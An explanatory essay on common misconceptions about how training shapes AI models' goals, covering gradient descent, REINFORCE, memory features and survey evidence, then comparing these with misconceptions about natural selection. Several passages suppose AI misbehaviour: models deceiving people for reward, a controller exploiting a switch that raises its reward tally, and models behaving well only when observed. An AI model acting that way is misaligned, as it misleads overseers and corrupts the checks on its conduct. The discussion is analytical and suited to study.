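# Intuitive misconceptions about how training shapes the goals of AI models

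## What does training do to a model?

People often explain what an AI model wants by pointing to its training. They may say that it wants reward because developers rewarded it, that its goal is to help because developers trained it to help, or that it has a certain goal because developers selected it for that goal. These explanations are folk theories, which are informal causal accounts that people use to explain or predict something without having been taught them. A folk theory becomes a misconception when it, or an inference someone draws from it, conflicts with how the process works. Education researchers have documented similar mistakes about natural selection.

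A bad inference can still reach a true conclusion. Someone might decide that a model seeks reward solely because the word "reward" appears in the description of its training. Careful tests of that model might still show that it does seek reward. Judging the reasoning separately from the conclusion requires some knowledge of what training does mechanically. The mechanics are simpler than the vocabulary suggests, because training changes the numbers that make up a model.

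### Parameters, loss and gradient

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) uses a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens as an example. Given "The quick brown fox", a model with that vocabulary outputs 32,000 probabilities that add up to 1, including one for "jumps".

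To improve the model, the training program needs a measure of how badly the model did, called the loss. For next-token prediction, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens gives "jumps" a chance of 1 in 32,000, for a loss of about 10.37. The loss is 0.69 at a probability of one half and 0 at certainty. The logarithm is mostly a convenience. The evenly spread model would give a whole nine-word sentence a probability of about 2.84 × 10⁻⁴¹, which is awkward to work with, and logarithms turn the product of the nine probabilities into a sum.

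The program then uses calculus to find, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter went up slightly. The full list of these rates is the gradient. Suppose that raising one parameter by 0.001 would cut the loss by 0.002. The rate for that parameter is −2, and with a step size of 0.01 the program raises it by 0.02. Gradient descent adjusts all the parameters at once in this way, so that the loss falls a little, and then repeats the calculation on fresh text. The program makes a great many small changes, each depending on the parameters' values just before it, and no one writes a purpose into the model at any point.

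### The stages of training

Training starts from random parameters. Pretraining then uses gradient descent to improve the model's next-token predictions on an enormous body of text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the result as a base model, generally not yet suited to practical use. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar facts about 2009, as if the prompt were part of a web page. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

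In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example questions with good answers, written by people or by other models. The loss is the same as in pretraining. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives both objectives, which differ only in the text they cover: pretraining scores every token, and fine-tuning scores the tokens of the answer, given the question. The steps are usually much smaller in fine-tuning. Lambert reports that the open model OLMo 2 had a peak step size of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in fine-tuning. So when a company describes a model as "trained to be helpful", part of that training was next-token prediction on helpful text.

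Reinforcement learning comes after that. The model generates its own answers and a grader scores them. The grader may be a program that checks a mathematical result or runs code against tests, or it may be a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. In the standard version, the predicted chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction.

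The share of training spent on this last stage varies a good deal. DeepSeek R1, the model that made reinforcement learning with checkable answers famous, used 147,000 hours of processor time on it, about 5% of the 2.8 million hours used to pretrain the underlying model. Lambert describes the share as growing since then. Several recent developers also train a set of specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and merge their skills into one final model. Kimi K3 drew on nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 on more than ten. Since a single model may have been trained on a dozen objectives, it is hard to infer its goal from "what it was trained to do".

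### Where the reward enters

In reinforcement learning the model goes by the name of a policy: a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, or, taken as a whole, the answer. The simplest way to train a policy on reward is an algorithm named REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. For one prompt and one sampled answer, the update, in the form that *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) gives it, comes to this:

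θ ← θ + α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

- θ (theta) stands for all the model's parameters, and the arrow means "replace with".
- α (alpha) is the step size, a small positive number that the developers choose.
- r is the reward, the number that the grader assigned to this answer.
- b is the baseline, a reference level that the program subtracts from the reward, often an average of other rewards.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y after prompt x.
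- ∇ log π(y | x) is the gradient of the logarithm of that probability, in other words the direction in parameter space that makes this answer more likely.

The formula follows from the training objective, which is the expected reward. This is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times its reward. Changing the parameters changes the probabilities, but the reward for a given answer is fixed, so the gradient of the objective is the sum of r(y) · ∇π(y | x). Because ∇π equals π · ∇ log π, that sum equals the average of r(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) over answers drawn from the model. A program can estimate this average by sampling some answers from the model and having them graded. It then uses the estimate to update the parameters.

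The reward acts only as a multiplier in the training update. It sets how far the parameters move and, once the baseline is subtracted, its sign determines whether they move towards the sampled answer or away from it. In the code that Lambert prints, a single line multiplies the log-probability of each answer by its reward above baseline, averages over the batch and flips the sign to make a loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the method "reward-weighted maximum likelihood", and Patel reaches the same formula by weighting each example in the fine-tuning loss by how good it was.

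The model does not normally receive the reward as an input. The grader scores the answer after the model has finished producing it, and the training program uses the score to adjust the model's parameters. The next prompt contains no record of the score. Developers can change this, for instance by putting earlier scores or the grading rules in the prompt, and a model may have learned a lot about graders from the text it trained on. But the update does not require any of this and would work the same way on a model with no concept of reward.

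### A worked example

A simple policy might have two actions, A and B, and one adjustable number for each. The lecture slides *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023) call these numbers "preferences", a loaded word for two parameters. The probability of A is e raised to A's number, divided by the sum of e raised to each number. Both numbers start at 0, so each action starts with a probability of 0.5.

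The policy samples A, and A earns a reward of 1. For this kind of policy, the REINFORCE rule raises the number for the sampled action by α · (r − b) · (1 − its probability) and lowers the number for the other action by α · (r − b) · (that action's own probability). With a step size (α) of 1 and no baseline (b = 0), A's number rises from 0 to 0.5 and B's falls from 0 to −0.5. The new probability of A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If A comes up again and earns another 1, its probability rises by less, to about 0.82, because A was already likely.

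If we now subtract a baseline of 1, the multiplier is 1 − 1 = 0, so both numbers stay the same and the probability of A remains 0.5. The policy took the same action and got the same reward as before, but this time it didn't change. The table gives other combinations, each starting from 0.5 with A as the sampled action.

| Reward | Baseline | Multiplier | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
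| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.73 |

The baseline doesn't change the average update. Suppose A always earns 1, B always earns 0, and the policy samples each half the time. Without a baseline, sampling A raises A's number by 0.5 and sampling B changes nothing, so A's number rises by 0.25 on average. With a baseline of 1, the policy comes to favour A only through the times it samples B, because sampling A now changes nothing. Sampling B gives a multiplier of −1, which lowers B's number by 0.5 and raises A's by 0.5, so the average rise in A's number is again 0.25.

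Baselines are standard because they make the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* uses the average of all rewards so far, including the newest, so the first reward always equals its baseline and has no effect. For language models, one common method samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. If all four answers to an easy question are right, each gets a multiplier of 1 − 1 = 0 and the question doesn't change the model. If only one is right, it gets a multiplier of 1 and the three wrong ones get −⅓ each.

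Later algorithms add more conditions of this kind. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) stops making a rewarded action more likely once its probability has risen past a set ratio to its old value, however high the reward. A reward affects the update only by comparison with the other rewards available, so a reward of 1 can do nothing and a reward of 0 can make an action less likely. The everyday picture of reward as a treat, something good in itself that the model gets and then wants again, doesn't obviously account for either case.

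### Supplied answers and sampled answers

Supervised learning pushes the model towards an answer that someone supplied, even if the model has never produced that answer. If the model gives the answer a tiny probability, the loss is large. Reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it sampled itself, so an answer it never samples gets no reward.

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) demonstrates this limit. Prakash and Buvanesh gave a small language model of 1.5 billion parameters a star-shaped graph with ten arms, each ten nodes long, and asked for the path from the centre to a named tip. Only a correct path earned reward, and the untrained model never found one. With no rewards, the gradients were zero, so plain reinforcement learning did not change the model. Three more elaborate methods, meant to help when success is rare, also failed.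 Prakash and Buvanesh then mixed in an equal share of easier graphs, with five arms of five nodes, which the model could sometimes solve. After training on this mixture with the same algorithm, the model solved around 85% of the hard graphs.

The easier graphs helped because a network uses the same parameters for every answer. In the two-action example each action had its own number, but in a network an update that makes one answer more likely also changes what the model does in situations that never came up. A model that Prakash and Buvanesh trained only on the five-arm graphs still solved about 65% of the ten-arm ones. Reinforcement learning adjusts the answers the model sampled, but it also changes other behavior, and the update rule alone is not enough to predict which.

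Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning do differ, but less than their names suggest. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) considers the case where a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and there is no baseline. Wrong answers then contribute nothing to the update, so it has the same direction as the update for supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. An argument that reinforcement learning must produce a desire for reward, if based only on what the update does to the parameters, must therefore also apply to this kind of fine-tuning, which most people would find strange.

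Adding a baseline makes reinforcement learning differ from fine-tuning on a selection of good answers, because answers that score below the baseline get a negative weight and the update makes them less likely. As Patel points out, a model that trains only on its best answers gets no signal about what was wrong with the others.

### After training

Once developers release a model, its parameters usually stop changing, an arrangement that *SoftModel* (2026) describes as almost universal. A conversation can still have a large effect on what the model does, because everything in it is part of the input. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares two ways of giving a model a fact. In the first, the researchers train the fact into the parameters and then ask about it without stating it in the prompt. In the second, they leave the original model unchanged and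 put the fact in the prompt next to the question. The unchanged model can use the fact only while it is in the prompt.

Thanking a chatbot or telling it off does not reinforce anything in the technical sense, unless the developer later uses a record of the conversation for more training. Researchers have studied models that keep updating after release. According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), operators avoid this mainly because a model's benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one fixed set of weights.

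### Objective, behaviour and goal

Lambert uses a thermostat to introduce reinforcement learning. The thermostat reads the room temperature, switches a heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first it switches the heater at random. After enough trial and error, it might learn to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise.

The training objective here is the expected total of those rewards. It is a property of the algorithm, whose updates push it up. The behaviour is that the heater comes on in a cold room. A goal would be an outcome that the model represents and chooses actions to bring about, including in situations unlike its training. The thermostat may score as well as any policy could, but it has no goal in this sense. Its rule consists only of a temperature and a comparison, so it contains no reward and no representation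 of a future warm room.

Ordinary technical language often doesn't distinguish the objective used in training from the goals of the trained model. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) write in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* that the goal of the agent is to maximize cumulative reward. This is fine as mathematics, because "agent" is a placeholder in the problem statement and the sentence defines what counts as a solution. But the sentence becomes a claim about what a network represents if it is read as a description of a trained network, and the mathematics has not established that claim.

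The training objective doesn't settle which goal a model ends up with. The objective affects the parameters only through the multiplier, and what the multiplier strengthens depends on what the model happened to be doing. Training can also stop far from the maximum, as it did on the ten-arm graphs. And the same reward, given for a correct path, can produce quite different procedures. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in graphs with only two arms, the model often explored two branches and then committed to an answer, even on graphs with ten arms. When they mixed in graphs with very short arms, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections and showed no sign of backtracking. The objective itself often includes more than the reward people assume it maximizes, since training on human preferences usually subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

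Behaviour also leaves the goal open because different goals can lead to the same actions. A more capable controller than the thermostat might predict the results of its actions and choose among them. It could aim at a room temperature of 70°F, a thermometer reading of 70°F, or a high tally of reward. As long as the thermometer works and the tally depends on it, controllers with these goals would all act the same way and earn the same reward, so watching them in training would never tell them apart. If someone put a hot lamp beside the thermometer in a cold room, the controller that aims at the reading would turn the heater off, while the one that aims at the room temperature would keep it on, provided it had other evidence of the cold. If someone added a switch that raises the tally directly, the controller that aims at the tally would try to use it.

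A language model starts reinforcement learning with parameters already shaped by a great deal of human text, some of it about tests, scores and the people who give them. If the model reaches a high-scoring answer by working out what the grader is looking for, the update makes it more likely to do so again, just as it would reinforce any other method that earned the same score. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether it amounts to wanting reward. The update rule is compatible with a model that wants reward and with one that doesn't, so the evidence has to come from looking inside particular models or from situations where the two would act differently.

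## Which mistaken accounts of training recur, and who holds them?

The update rule does not settle what goals a trained model has, but people often assume an answer, and their assumptions tend to follow a few patterns. This table gives typical phrasings, not quotations.

| Folk theory | Typical wording | What people may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers write the goals in | "They programmed it to be polite." | If the model behaves badly, someone wrote that in and can delete it. |
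| The model wants reward | "It does that to get more reward." | It will deceive people whenever deception scores better. |
| The model has the goal it was trained for | "They trained it to help, so it wants to help." | It will pursue the same goal in new situations. |
| The model has the goal that training selected it for | "Training selected for honesty, so honesty is its goal." | A high score in training proves that it has the goal. |
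| The model changed because it needed to or tried to | "It kept failing, so it found a way." | A model under enough pressure will develop whatever it lacks. |
| The model keeps learning from each conversation | "I told it off, so it won't do that again." | One user's corrections, or secrets, will reach everyone. |
| A fixed true self lies beneath the training | "The polite version is a mask." | Without the later training, we would see what it really wants. |

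One short explanation can lead to several of these misconceptions. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a lesson plan for Czech schools, a chicken that gets a reward only for pecking at a pink dot stands for the program. According to the plan, the program "tries out different strategies and figures out which ones" work best, and its goal is to collect as many points as possible. This fairly describes the whole training system, but a pupil who takes "the program" to mean the trained model will conclude that the model improves by its own effort and wants points.

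In a 2022 forum post, *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Ringer gives a similar explanation in order to reject it. On this account, a dog likes biscuits and learns that sitting brings more of them, and a computer likewise does more of what we like "so it can get more reward". Ringer also recalls misreading an experiment with the video game CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and when they moved the coin to the left, the agent still went right. Ringer first thought the agent had wanted the coin during training and now wanted to go right. Ringer had assumed that the agent started with the goal its trainers intended, and so had to suppose that its goal later changed.

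Ringer prefers to compare training to breeding. A trainer asks 100 dogs to sit and breeds only from those that do, and no dog ever gets a biscuit. This comparison can lead to a different mistake, that of concluding that a model has a goal because training selected it for that goal. Ringer avoids this by pointing out that the CoinRun training favoured both "move towards the coin" and "always move to the right".

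### Goals written in by hand

*How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reanalyses a poll of 2,301 American adults that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research ran in August 2025. When asked how AI systems learn to write, 39% said that the systems read huge amounts of text, which Mishra counts as the correct answer. Another 33% thought that programmers wrote down rules for writing, and 23% thought that people typed in answers to millions of questions. When asked what a chatbot does when it replies, 45% said that it looks up the exact answer in a database, and only 28% correctly said that it guesses which words should come next. Another 21% chose a script of prewritten responses, and 6% chose a human in the background. Regular users did no better on this question, with 27% correct.

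If a chatbot follows rules or a script, its behaviour comes from something a person wrote, and any goals it has presumably come from there too. The claim about goals is an inference, since neither question mentioned them. One of the "wrong" answers is partly right, because people do write example answers for supervised fine-tuning, though the model learns from them and doesn't store them as a list to look up.

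Studies with open questions give less clear results. Mertala, Fagerlund and colleagues (2024), in *Finnish primary school students' conceptions of machine learning*, asked 197 pupils what machine learning is, without hinting that people teach the machines. Only 7.6% described it as coding. Some 34% said it meant teaching machines, and 37.1% thought it meant learning about machines or learning with their help, which suggests that many were guessing from the phrase itself.

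Teachers also struggled to explain what ChatGPT does between receiving an instruction and giving an answer. Aji, Amriani and colleagues (2026) asked 132 schoolteachers this question in *A Survey of AI Misconception and Adoption Among Indonesian K-12 Teachers*. Of the answers, 69.2% did little more than restate the question, for instance by saying that ChatGPT processes the instruction and produces text. Another 21.5% described a search of the internet or a database. The percentages are rough because the researchers recruited through their own contacts and used a language model to sort the answers.

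Even computing students seldom think of training first when explaining a language model's errors. Pope and Tedre (2026), in *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, asked 162 first-year students at a Finnish university why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. Before the students had trained a small model themselves, only 13% mentioned the training data. Many people may have no settled account of training, and may choose "programmers wrote rules" in a poll because it is on the list and sounds like what programmers do.

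When they answer in their own words, some people say that developers fix in advance some or all of what a model does. *Identifying Secondary School Students' Misconceptions about Machine Learning* (Marx, Witt and Leonhardt, 2024) reports interviews with five pupils about facial recognition and ChatGPT, and lists this idea, "Programmed Behavior", as one of six misconceptions. Teaching can strengthen this misconception. *Impact of a Data-driven Teaching Approach on 9th Graders Conceptual Understanding* (Marx, Leonhardt and Bergner, 2026) tested 83 German pupils before and after a three-hour workshop. After the workshop, fewer pupils accepted the correct statement that ChatGPT generates text using rules it has learned itself. The researchers suspect that the workshop's emphasis on developers' decisions caused the drop.

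Developers write the code that defines and trains the network, but training sets the parameters. So there is no line of code for politeness that an engineer could delete, and a model can pick up a habit that nobody planned or noticed.

The theory is closest to the truth for the system prompt, the instructions that a company places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. According to *Technological folie à deux* (2025), companies ship chatbots with rule-based instructions of this kind. If a shop's system prompt tells the model to recommend the shop's own products, someone has written that aim in by hand, and deleting the sentence may well remove it. But the sentence works only because earlier training made the model likely to follow instructions.

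Developers also influence a model's goals indirectly, by choosing the training examples and writing the grading rules, but neither determines which goal the model ends up with.

### Learning from every conversation

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory feature. One common view was that the system keeps training on what users tell it. One participant wondered whether it worked by relabelling old chats and putting them "into its model for training", and worried about where the data would end up. Others thought the system forgot everything when a chat ended, and some of them started new chats to clear a mistake the model kept repeating.

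*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) reports an earlier set of 19 interviews with ChatGPT users, which suggest where the belief comes from. Ten participants thought their messages could serve as training data, and two of them believed ChatGPT was training a personal model for them. One of the two had noticed the answers getting much better over the course of a conversation. The improvement was probably real, but the earlier messages in the model's input are enough to explain it. The other didn't like to share an account, in case someone else's messages spoiled the training.

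*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes a third kind of memory besides the parameters and the current input. This external memory, which explains much of the confusion, is information that the product stores outside the model, such as user profiles and past chats. The product can add some of it to a later prompt.

Suppose someone tells a chatbot to stop apologizing, and the product saves the request as a note. In a new conversation a week later, the product adds the note to the prompt and the chatbot doesn't apologize. The model's parameters haven't changed, though to the user it looks as if the model has learned not to apologize. Other users' chatbots apologize as much as ever, and deleting the note would probably bring the apologies back.

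The user may not know that the note exists. According to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), recent audits suggest that products create the vast majority of memory entries in the background, without users noticing at the time. The paper also reports that most users wrongly assume that what they disclose stays within one chat. So "it forgets everything" is also a misconception, and it may be the more harmful one for anyone with something private to say.

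Companies may also use the conversations to train later models. In *Survey*, a June 2026 poll of 1,944 American adults by the search company DuckDuckGo, 53% did not know or were not sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default. DuckDuckGo has an interest here because it promotes its own chat service as private. If a company does train on a conversation, the effect comes later, through a new set of parameters, and depends on which data the company keeps and what it rewards. A user who scolds a chatbot for flattery might contribute one example among millions to a future model, and that example may not push the model in the direction the user intended.

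It is hard to say how common the belief in constant learning is. It appeared among the pupils in Marx, Witt and Leonhardt's study of five pupils. In Aji and colleagues' survey, 4.6% of the teachers (about six people) described ChatGPT as adapting to its users, for example by learning their habits. Some of them may have been thinking of ChatGPT's memory feature, in which case they were partly right.

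### A true self beneath the training

Some people think of a chatbot as two things, an original model with its own character and a layer of manners on top. They think polite answers come from the layer, while strange or hostile ones reveal the original model. Lin describes a closely related belief, that fine-tuning puts a removable filter over a neutral core. People who hold these beliefs differ on whether the core is neutral or has wishes of its own, but they all assume that later training leaves it intact.

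Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning overwrite the parameter values that pretraining set, so the base model does not remain intact inside the chatbot. A developer may have kept a copy of the base model, but that is a separate file and plays no part in producing the chatbot's answers.

The base model is also a poor candidate for a true self. It continues whatever text it receives, so it will produce a kind doctor, a bored teenager or a villain, depending on the opening lines. It isn't neutral either, since pretraining, as Lin notes, already gives it the norms, gaps and biases of its data.

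Much of what a model learns in pretraining survives, because the later stages adjust the pretrained model instead of starting afresh. A tendency from pretraining can therefore show up when someone writes an unusual prompt. That tendency is part of the current model, but so is everything the later stages added, so there is no more reason to treat the tendency as what the model "really" wants.

People have tried to remove the censorship from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights. Lin describes two sources of this censorship on topics such as the Tiananmen protests of 1989. The first is a set of separate filters in the official app, which monitor the conversation and can interrupt or overwrite an answer. These filters are a detachable layer, since removing them leaves the model unchanged. The second is the training itself, which made the model likely to refuse or to give the party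 line. That tendency stays in the weights when someone downloads them.

Outside groups have reduced this second kind of censorship too. One approach was to fine-tune the model on factual answers to the questions it used to refuse, which reduced refusals and left its reasoning ability unchanged. The new answers depended on what the groups chose to train on, and other training data would have produced a different model. People might still mistake the result for a real R1 that the censorship had been hiding.

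Another approach was to find the parameters most associated with censorship and edit or remove them, which left benchmark scores largely intact. This is better evidence for the layer theory, since nobody had to supply new answers. It suggests that one trained behaviour can be fairly separate from the rest of a model. However, the edited model is still the product of pretraining and all the other fine-tuning, not an untouched original.

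A model might also behave well only when it appears to be observed. This claim is about what the current model does in different situations, and researchers can test it. If it were true of a model, the hidden behaviour could have come from any stage of training, including the last.

There seem to be no figures on how many people believe in a hidden self. Lin calls the filter version common but gives no count. In the AI policies of several publishers and psychology associations, Lin found all five of the other misconceptions in some form, but not this one. A study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, summarized in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), provides some related evidence. When a chatbot gave a nonsensical reply, people with a computing background or long experience of such systems treated it as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had acted of its own accord, and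 found the reply uncanny. That is close to treating the reply as a sign of a hidden self, though the summary doesn't report that anyone went that far.

### Do specialists make the same mistakes?

The polls and classroom studies are about people who mostly don't build AI systems. For those who do, or who write about AI risk, the evidence is mostly forum arguments. Ringer's post is unusual because Ringer admits to having made the mistake it describes. Ringer had accepted the common argument that people will sometimes reward a model for deceiving them, that models will exploit this to get more reward, and that they will therefore become deceptive. Ringer had done so because of a misunderstanding of how reinforcement learning works, and reports seeing others make "the exact same mistake". But Ringer gives no examples or numbers, and thinks that most alignment researchers who talk this way are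 using shorthand.

Shorthand is hard to tell from error by wording alone. A researcher may say that a model "wants reward" while knowing perfectly well that the reward is a multiplier in an update. Lin cites research showing that human-like language about AI has become more common in computer science papers, but this doesn't show that more researchers misunderstand training. A better sign is how a person supports their conclusions. If they say that a model will cheat because it wants reward, and give no other reason, their argument depends on that phrase, whereas an account of how training could have strengthened cheating would still work without it. Ringer similarly recommends rewriting the argument without the word "reward" to see whether it is still convincing.

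People who understand the mechanism can still make bad inferences. The same post concludes that a model's learned goal will obviously not be to get more reward, since the model never sees the reward. That doesn't follow either, because a model can know about rewards from the text it trained on. Lin uses "folk theory" for a way of explaining things, whoever does the explaining, and thinks the same researcher can hold both informal and technical accounts. That seems plausible, but nobody appears to have surveyed the people who train models about what they believe about the models' goals.

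### Is there a test for these beliefs?

There appears to be no validated test of what people believe about how training shapes a model's goals. The closest is the Concept Inventory on Machine Learning, the validated German-language questionnaire that Marx and colleagues used with their ninth-graders. It covers seven ideas and has two questions on each, one about facial recognition and one about ChatGPT. In most questions, pupils mark several statements true or false, and the false statements come from misconceptions that earlier studies found. Two of the seven ideas bear on the folk theories here: developers don't specify a model's parameters by hand, and learning happens during training, not during use. The other five concern how a model derives patterns from data, who selects the data, how good the data are, the role of probability and how developers evaluate the result.

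A pupil could get full marks on the German questionnaire and still believe that any model trained with rewards must want rewards. Other tests have similar gaps. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) lists AI-CI, a 20-question inventory that covers general AI concepts, logic systems, general machine learning concepts and supervised learning, but not reinforcement learning. It also lists SAIL4ALL, a set of 52 items on what AI is, what it can do, how it works and how people should use it. Mannila, Henry and colleagues (2026) are developing another inventory for the general public. The title of their paper, *Towards Validating an Artificial Intelligence Concept Inventory for Non-Experts (AICI-NE)*, indicates that it is not yet validated.

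## What mistakes do people make about evolution?

Biology teachers, by contrast, have had a standard multiple-choice test of beliefs about natural selection since 2002, the Conceptual Inventory of Natural Selection. Its wrong answers are mistakes that students commonly make. Researchers have collected such mistakes since the 1970s from schoolchildren, medical students, museum visitors and people training to teach biology.

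### How natural selection works

Natural selection happens when individuals in a population have different traits (variation), offspring tend to share their parents' traits (inheritance), and some traits lead to more offspring than others (differential reproduction). Those traits then become more common from one generation to the next.

*Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education* (Kampourakis, 2020) uses the example of green and brown beetles in a mostly brown habitat, where birds eat more of the green ones. Suppose there are 50 of each colour, and 20 green beetles and 40 brown ones survive to breed. If every survivor leaves the same number of offspring, all of its own colour, the brown share rises from 50% to 67%. With the same odds of survival, it reaches 80% in the next generation and 89% in the one after, without any beetle changing colour.

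The brown colour first appeared through mutation, an error in copying DNA. As Gregory explains in *Understanding Natural Selection* (2009), the chance that a mutation occurs doesn't depend on whether it will be useful. Most mutations make no difference to survival or reproduction, and most of the others do harm. So adaptation takes two steps. Mutation produces new variants, and differences in reproduction then make some of them more common. A 1% advantage in reproduction can be enough, given many generations. People who misunderstand evolution often merge the two steps and think that animals acquire a trait because it would help them.

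### Purpose and need

*Teleological minds* (Kelemen, 2011) sorts students' mistaken explanations into three kinds and divides the last, elaborated need-based explanations, into two subtypes. The table gives typical answers to the question "Why do giraffes have long necks?"

| Kind of explanation | Typical answer | Supposed cause |
|---|---|---|
| Basic function-based | "So that they can reach high food." | What the neck does now |
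| Basic need-based | "They needed them to reach high food." | A need, with no mechanism |
| Elaborated need-based (effort) | "They kept stretching for the leaves, so their necks grew." | The animals' own efforts |
| Elaborated need-based (design) | "Nature adapted them so they could survive." | An agent outside the animals |

If it's offered as the whole explanation, the function-based answer gets the order of events backwards, because a long neck has to exist before it can reach anything. The basic need-based answer gets the order right, since the hunger came before the long neck, but it doesn't explain how a need could change an animal's body. Animals often lack things they need. For example, Kampourakis describes a film in which two orcas drown a newborn grey whale, which would have survived if whales had gills.

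The elaborated answers do supply a mechanism, but it comes from human action, either trying hard or planning ahead. Kelemen suspects that these answers are the hardest to correct because the student has to give up a fairly coherent theory, though the evidence for this is preliminary. Elaborated answers may also be more common than they appear. A student who writes "so that they can reach high food" may be abbreviating any of the other answers in the table, or even the correct account, and an open question without follow-up won't show which.

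Battisti's (2004) Brigham Young University thesis, *Prevalence of Teleological and Lamarckian Misconceptions of Natural Selection Among College Students*, examined which wrong answers on the Conceptual Inventory attracted 1,192 students in an introductory biology course for non-majors. Battisti used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each student's understanding together, to find which answers students at a given level tend to choose. Students with an average understanding favoured the answers that organisms change because they need or want to, and that they pass on traits they acquired. The test's hardest topics were how a population changes, where variation comes from, whether it is heritable and how new species arise.

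Students also give such answers when the questions aren't multiple choice. In one study that Gregory tabulates, Kampourakis and Zogza tested and interviewed 100 Greek pupils aged 14 and 15. Purposeful change in response to need appeared in 53% of the pupils' explanations of adaptation, and natural selection in only 2%.

### Inheriting what the parents acquired

A student may say that cave animals stopped using their eyes, so their young were born with weaker ones, and eventually the eyes disappeared. This explanation is Lamarckian, meaning it relies on animals passing on traits they acquired through use or effort during life. It fails because the cells that produce eggs and sperm are separate from the rest of the body. Building muscle doesn't alter the DNA in those cells, so a blacksmith's children don't inherit his strong arms.

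Surveys suggest that the belief is common among both students and future teachers. About half of 192 Brazilian high school students in Gregory's table explained change by use and disuse. Among 167 trainee teachers in New York, 20% gave the same explanation and 25% appealed to need. Those who planned to teach biology made much the same mistakes as the others. In Germany, 20% of 1,228 prospective teachers believed that offspring inherit acquired traits.

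The mistaken belief that acquired traits can be inherited is named after the French naturalist Lamarck, but Gregory points out that people had already held it for more than 2,000 years. Even Darwin, who explained the blindness of some burrowing rodents by natural selection, attributed the missing eyes of cave animals "wholly to disuse". In Lamarck's theory, published 50 years before Darwin's, new surroundings lead animals into new habits, and the organs they use more grow while those they neglect shrink. Lamarck also believed that living things have a built-in tendency to become more complex, which students rarely mention. Students who say that giraffes grew long necks because they wanted the leaves are making a different mistake. Lamarck did not think that animals change by consciously wanting to, although people often attribute that idea to him.

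### A whole species changing together

The beetle population turned brown because brown beetles left more offspring than others. A student might say instead that the beetles turned brown because the birds kept eating them, which sounds similar but implies that every beetle changed color.

Psychologists trace this mistake to essentialism, the assumption that all members of a species share an underlying nature and that the differences between them are unimportant. If the beetles are all basically alike, there are no differences for selection to act on, so the species can change only if its members change together. The need to escape the birds then seems like a natural cause of the change, because all the beetles share it.

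Shtulman tested 29 high school students and 13 undergraduates in Massachusetts, in a study that Gregory summarizes. Of their answers about variation, 47% described the whole species transforming, 22% were correct and 31% were unclear. People who thought in terms of transformation explained evolution by need three times as often as those who thought in terms of variation. The sample was small, but other researchers have found similar results. Only 5 of 23 Swedish pupils who wrote essays on evolution mentioned variation within a species, and 41% of 71 Brazilian high school teachers suggested that individual organisms evolve.

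The same mistake turns up in accounts of antibiotic resistance. Many students think that contact with the drug makes each bacterium resistant. Gregory found a similar account on a US National Institutes of Health website, according to which microbes facing a drug evolve new defences "by changing their genetic structure". In Gregory's corrected version, a few bacteria in a large population happen to be resistant already. The drug kills most of the rest, and the survivors' descendants make up more of each new generation.

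### Nature as an agent that chooses

"Nature chose the strongest giraffes" is wrong in a different way. It can describe a population that varies, and it may predict the right outcome, but it attributes that outcome to a decision when only births and deaths produced it. Biologists encourage this reading when they write that selection "favours" one variant or "experiments with" another. Darwin wrote of natural selection "daily and hourly scrutinizing" every variation. He later admitted that the term seemed to imply conscious choice, but expected readers to disregard this once they were used to it.

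Kelemen reports a study in which 81 American undergraduates took the Conceptual Inventory and also rated their agreement with statements about nature from 0% to 100%. Average agreement was 73% with "I believe that Nature is a powerful being" and 59% with the statement that the Earth "is driven to preserve living things". Students who saw nature as an agent tended to choose more wrong answers on the inventory. The correlation was 0.45, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation in their scores. That is substantial, but it doesn't show whether the belief about nature causes the mistakes. Some students may also have interpreted "driven" loosely.

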